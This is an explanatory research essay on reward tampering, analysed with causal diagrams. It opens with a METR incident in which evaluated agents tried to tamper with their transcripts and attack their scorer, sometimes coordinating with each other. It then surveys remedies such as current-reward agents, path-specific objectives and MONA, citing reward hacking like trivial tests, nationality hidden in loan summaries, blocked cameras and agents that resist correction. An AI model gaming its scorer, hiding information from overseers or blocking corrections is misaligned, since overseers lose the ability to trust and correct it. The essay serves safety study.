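This incident needs two diagrams, one of the actual scorer and one of the scorer as the agents modelled it. In the first, an arrow leads from the answer to the score, but none leads from the transcript to the score, so the agents have no control incentive on their transcripts. The second adds an arrow from the transcript to the score. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An analyst who drew only the first diagram would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop.

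METR's evidence is extensive but hard to check. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did this reading, had taken part in the incident. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed such a lie.

### What stands in for reward when nobody is training

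An evaluation score does not train the agent, but the modeller still has to put something in the utility node, and one option is to keep the training reward. This choice fits METR's observation that the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to worry about a scorer reading it. METR is unsure of this explanation, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

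The instructions are another candidate, since they state the task in words. But they fit the incident badly, because they limited the agents to the intended weakness. An agent that cared mainly about following them would have reported that its task was impossible.

The goal that best fits the agents' behavior is a pass from the scorer they imagined. It explains why they kept working after they had the answers, and why one agent abandoned an experiment that would have helped the others after judging the risk to its own task too high. But other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One of them agreed to give up a large remaining budget, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." It believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it had little to lose, and its choice does not clearly show whether it cared more about the group's success than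 its own. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

The choice of utility affects the label, because interfering with the scorer is reward tampering only if the modeller uses the scorer to represent the reward process. Researchers could test the candidate utilities in a sealed copy of the environment by convincing the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. An agent that wants its own answer to pass should then submit it and stop, while one that wants the group to succeed should tell the others first. If an agent believed this about the scorer and kept attacking it, neither goal would explain its behaviour.

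## Redesigning the system and checking which failures remain

When an agent can gain reward along an unwanted path, designers can obstruct the path, for example by making every test file read-only. They can also change what the agent optimises so that the path no longer brings it any utility. Everitt and colleagues take the second approach in their paper on tampering. Most such redesigns delete an arrow from the diagram, and all leave some failures in place.

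### Judging the future by the current reward function

A standard agent gains by rewriting its reward function because the new function will give it more reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could change any part of their own code. He solved it by having the agent evaluate its predicted future with its current reward function. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t, while a current-reward agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). This deletes the arrow from each later reward function to the reward the agent is trying to maximise.

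In rocks-and-diamonds, the starting function mistakenly pays +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. With three rocks and one diamond, the agent's options compare as follows once everything is in place:

| Plan | Reward per step, as a standard agent counts it | Reward per step, by the starting function |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the tiles, gather the rocks | 3 | 3 |
| Step on the diamond tile, gather everything | 4 | 2 |
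| Visit the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A current-reward agent therefore has no reason to step on the tile. But if somebody corrects its reward function, it will then act on the new one. It could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and, after the correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two forms of the agent, one that takes such reversals into account and one that doesn't.

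The first form accounts for later changes to its reward function when it plans. It predicts that it would gather the diamond if the user corrected that function. Its current function values the diamond at −1, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The diagram still contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, through which the agent affects its later reward function and therefore its later actions. This agent still tampers, but only to keep its reward function unchanged.

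The second form ignores later changes and plans as if it will choose all its future actions with the current function, so it expects no loss from a correction. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds. This good result depends partly on the layout of the grid, where the user stands directly in the agent's way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

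Common algorithms may already differ in this respect. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, may plan for changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action will follow, may ignore them. Designers who mainly fear accidental damage to the reward function might prefer an agent that plans for changes, and those who want to be able to correct it should prefer one that ignores them.

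Neither form repairs a flawed reward function. Suppose the coding agent judges its program by the tests as they were before it acted. Editing a writable file now earns no reward, but hard-coding still earns more than an honest attempt. The agent therefore hard-codes in every task, and the designers still get nothing.

### Three assumptions behind the result

Everitt and colleagues' claims about current-reward agents depend on arrows that they leave out of the diagram:

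- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent that plans for changes might alter the function just to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful.
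- Rewards are *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the reward function in force then. Suppose, to take a constructed case, that the current function adds a bonus whenever a later reward function is a generous one. The agent would then gain by making later functions generous.

The form that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions, but even those can fail in ordinary settings. For example, a test file that other teams also use is not private, so an agent might edit it to influence what those teams do.

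### Learning the reward function without influencing it

An agent that ignores corrections also won't seek them out. Two other designs let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. Both aim for a learning process whose expected result doesn't depend on what the agent does.

In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward function itself, which is hidden from it, and treats information from the user only as evidence about that function. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the intended function. In rocks-and-diamonds, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore a source it considered untrustworthy.

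The weak point is the agent's model of the user. Suppose the agent initially believes that the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that the user's corrections are right 90% of the time. A correction in favour of diamonds raises their probability to 0.9. If the designers had told the agent that corrections are right only half the time, the probability would stay at 0.5. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended task, but this assumption does not describe data that the agent has corrupted.

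A *counterfactual reward* agent does not need such a model. It predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. This cuts the path from its actual actions, through the reward function, to the reward. If the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, the predicted function rewards diamonds, so the agent gathers diamonds. But if the safe policy never takes the agent to the user, the predicted function still rewards rocks. The agent must also have learned how the user makes corrections, and users must behave the same way in the imagined case as in the real one.

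Under assumptions like the three above, an agent of either design has an incentive to influence the user's data or the reward function only to make it more informative. The agent might do this by asking questions, which is welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it might also interrogate the user by force. Both agents can also ignore a genuine correction. A direct learner ignores a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. A counterfactual agent ignores one that the user would not have made under the safe policy, which could happen when the user is reacting to something the agent has just done.

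Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches so that the agent learns from the user but ignores possible changes to the learning process. The user could then switch off a learning process that was causing trouble, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Protecting the reward input

The agents described so far may still tape pictures of diamonds to their cameras, because their reward depends on what they observe even when the reward function is unaltered. One remedy is a *history-based* reward function, which takes into account everything the agent has observed and done. In the version of rocks-and-diamonds with fake images, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops.

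This remedy keeps every arrow in the diagram, including those on the path from the agent's action through the camera to the reward, but the reward function no longer rewards the agent for using that path. Everitt and colleagues prove only that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Anyone who could write down that policy would find it easier to program the agent with it directly. A useful function would have to recognise success by many different routes, which is much harder when the agent can falsify the evidence. History-based rewards do not stop function tampering in general, since the original function cannot penalise the agent after the agent has replaced it.

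A *belief-based* reward function, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. Observations then affect the reward only by changing those beliefs. An agent that fakes a diamond gains nothing if it still believes the goal area is empty. In the gridworld, the agent has reason to keep track of the real diamonds, because adding a fifth fake clears the view so that they are visible again. If the fakes were permanent, the real diamonds might never affect another image, and a model trained only to predict images could lose track of them.

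The beliefs come from a predictive model, which the agent might be able to change. One model could represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another could represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Swapping the models would then make the same reward function encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, even against further training, but an agent that ignores them has no incentive to influence the model, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

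The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. This could be a serious obstacle for large neural networks, because nobody yet knows how to read their beliefs reliably. Under the stated assumptions, solving this problem would leave an agent with no incentive for either kind of tampering, provided it judges the future by its current reward function, ignores later changes to that function and receives rewards based on its beliefs.

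### Leaving a path out of the objective

The same idea applies to things other than the reward process. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. A user's political opinions are an example. A company may not want to reward a recommender for giving people the "right" opinions, but it may still want to remove the recommender's incentive to change them.

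A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate variable had behaved as it would under some default action. If Z is the delicate variable, a is the action and ā is the default, the agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)). This deletes every path from the action through Z to the utility.

In the earlier recommender example, starting with an extreme post loses one click but raises the average from 5 to 5.8 by making 60% of users extreme. The recommender can now also show a documentary, which gets 5.5 clicks and changes 30% of users' opinions, but the change in opinion does not affect how much they click. All the numbers are invented. The default action is to show the balanced post, after which everyone stays moderate.

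| First post | Expected clicks | Clicks if opinions stay as after the balanced post | Clicks minus a penalty of 5 for each user whose opinions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme | 5.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Documentary | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

An ordinary recommender picks the extreme post. A path-specific one picks the documentary, because it gives no weight to the change in opinions either way. The last column shows a simple *impact measure*, which penalises the agent for moving opinions away from the baseline and favours the balanced post. Ward and colleagues write that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". An agent with an impact measure still has a control incentive on opinions, and may try to stop users from developing new interests. A path-specific agent will not do that, but it does nothing to prevent echo chambers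 that arise as a side effect.

A small test in the 2022 paper shows the same contrast. An agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 by a long path, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

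Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They also simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues show that current-reward and counterfactual reward agents are special cases of their approach, with the reward function as the delicate variable, so those agents need stability too.

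The objective is also hard to calculate. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't determine them, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. In the table, the 4 for the extreme post must come from a causal model that separates the post's appeal from its effect on opinions. The remedy based on predicted clicks is flawed because a predictor fitted to past sessions would give 5.8.

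### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits require preparation, such as unlocking a file in one message and editing it in the next. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. At least two of the steps must each be necessary for the high return.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA reinforces it only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the diagram, later rewards are no longer utility nodes for the current action. The paper proves that a control incentive remains on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward.

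The difference matters if every test file starts out read-only and the coding agent can unlock it. Ordinary training reinforces the unlocking because the edit that follows earns a reward of 0.9. Under MONA, unlocking earns only what the overseer thinks it is worth, which should be little if honest work doesn't require it. But if a file is already writable, editing it takes one step, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive to do it. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to hard-code the answers, which the paper gives as an example of a single-step hack.

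Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less observed reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

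In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

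The third environment, Camera Dropbox, involves input tampering. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original training data. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never exploited the camera and did the intended task in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheating.

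These results depend on the approval staying independent of the action's actual consequences. In the loan task, the researchers also tested approval based on the decisions a frozen model made from the agent's summaries. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that those decisions reflected nationality, and the hacking returned. In the diagram, this kind of approval adds an arrow from later events to the agent's utility.

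Approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which real designers won't have. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. His best run had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating here is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

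Wang and colleagues name MONA as a remedy for deception in AI agents, and separately recommend rewarding individual tool calls. Step-level rewards alone are not enough, because the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments also received them and still cheated. Because of its short horizon, a MONA agent will not learn even a brilliant strategy if its overseer can't recognise it as promising. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, because developers could still detect and patch their misbehaviour. That judgement may need revisiting, since the attack on Hugging Face a year later took many steps.

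The main problem that remains after MONA is judging single actions well. Ward and colleagues consider giving human raters a helper agent, or tools that interpret the network's internals. Both can make a flawed answer easier to spot, but a path still runs from the agent's behaviour, through the human's preferences, to the feedback. The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the human, and now also has one to fool the helper or the tools. The helper might also collude with the agent.

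### When the trained agent is not the optimal one

These results about removed incentives apply to policies that are optimal for a stated objective, so they guarantee nothing about a goal that training produced by accident. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though it had no incentive to, since only the coin earned reward.

A redesigned agent could still tamper with its tests. Suppose designers train a coding agent to judge its work by the original tests, but every file in training is read-only. The new objective gives the agent no incentive to edit the tests, yet training cannot correct a policy that would edit writable files, because the agent never encounters any. Designers therefore need to include opportunities to tamper in training, and then test the finished agent on new ones.

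Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limit for MONA. A model with its own character may pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. A short-sighted agent may also take the first step of an exploit by accident, because that step looked good for another reason.

The table shows how each remedy affects the incentives if its assumptions hold. The last column is the same in every row because no remedy determines which goal the agent learns.

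| Remedy | Specification gaming | Reward function tampering | Input tampering | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward, planning for changes | remains | no incentive to raise the score, but an incentive to block corrections | remains | no guarantee |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | remains | removed | remains | no guarantee |
| Direct learning | remains if the model of the user is wrong | removed, except for an incentive to gain information | needs a further remedy | no guarantee |
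| Counterfactual reward | remains if the predicted function is flawed | removed, except for an incentive to gain information | needs a further remedy | no guarantee |
| History-based reward | remains unless the function recognises the task | remains | removed if the function recognises honest histories | no guarantee |
| Belief-based reward | remains, including through misread beliefs | needs a further remedy | removed if beliefs track the task and the function reads them correctly | no guarantee |
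| Path-specific objective | remains on the permitted paths | removed if the reward function is treated as delicate | removed if the sensor is treated as delicate | no guarantee |
| MONA | multi-step removed, single-step remains | multi-step removed, single-step remains | multi-step removed, single-step remains | no guarantee |
| Helper agents and interpretability | easier to detect, but the incentive remains | not addressed | easier to detect, but the incentive to deceive raters remains | no guarantee |
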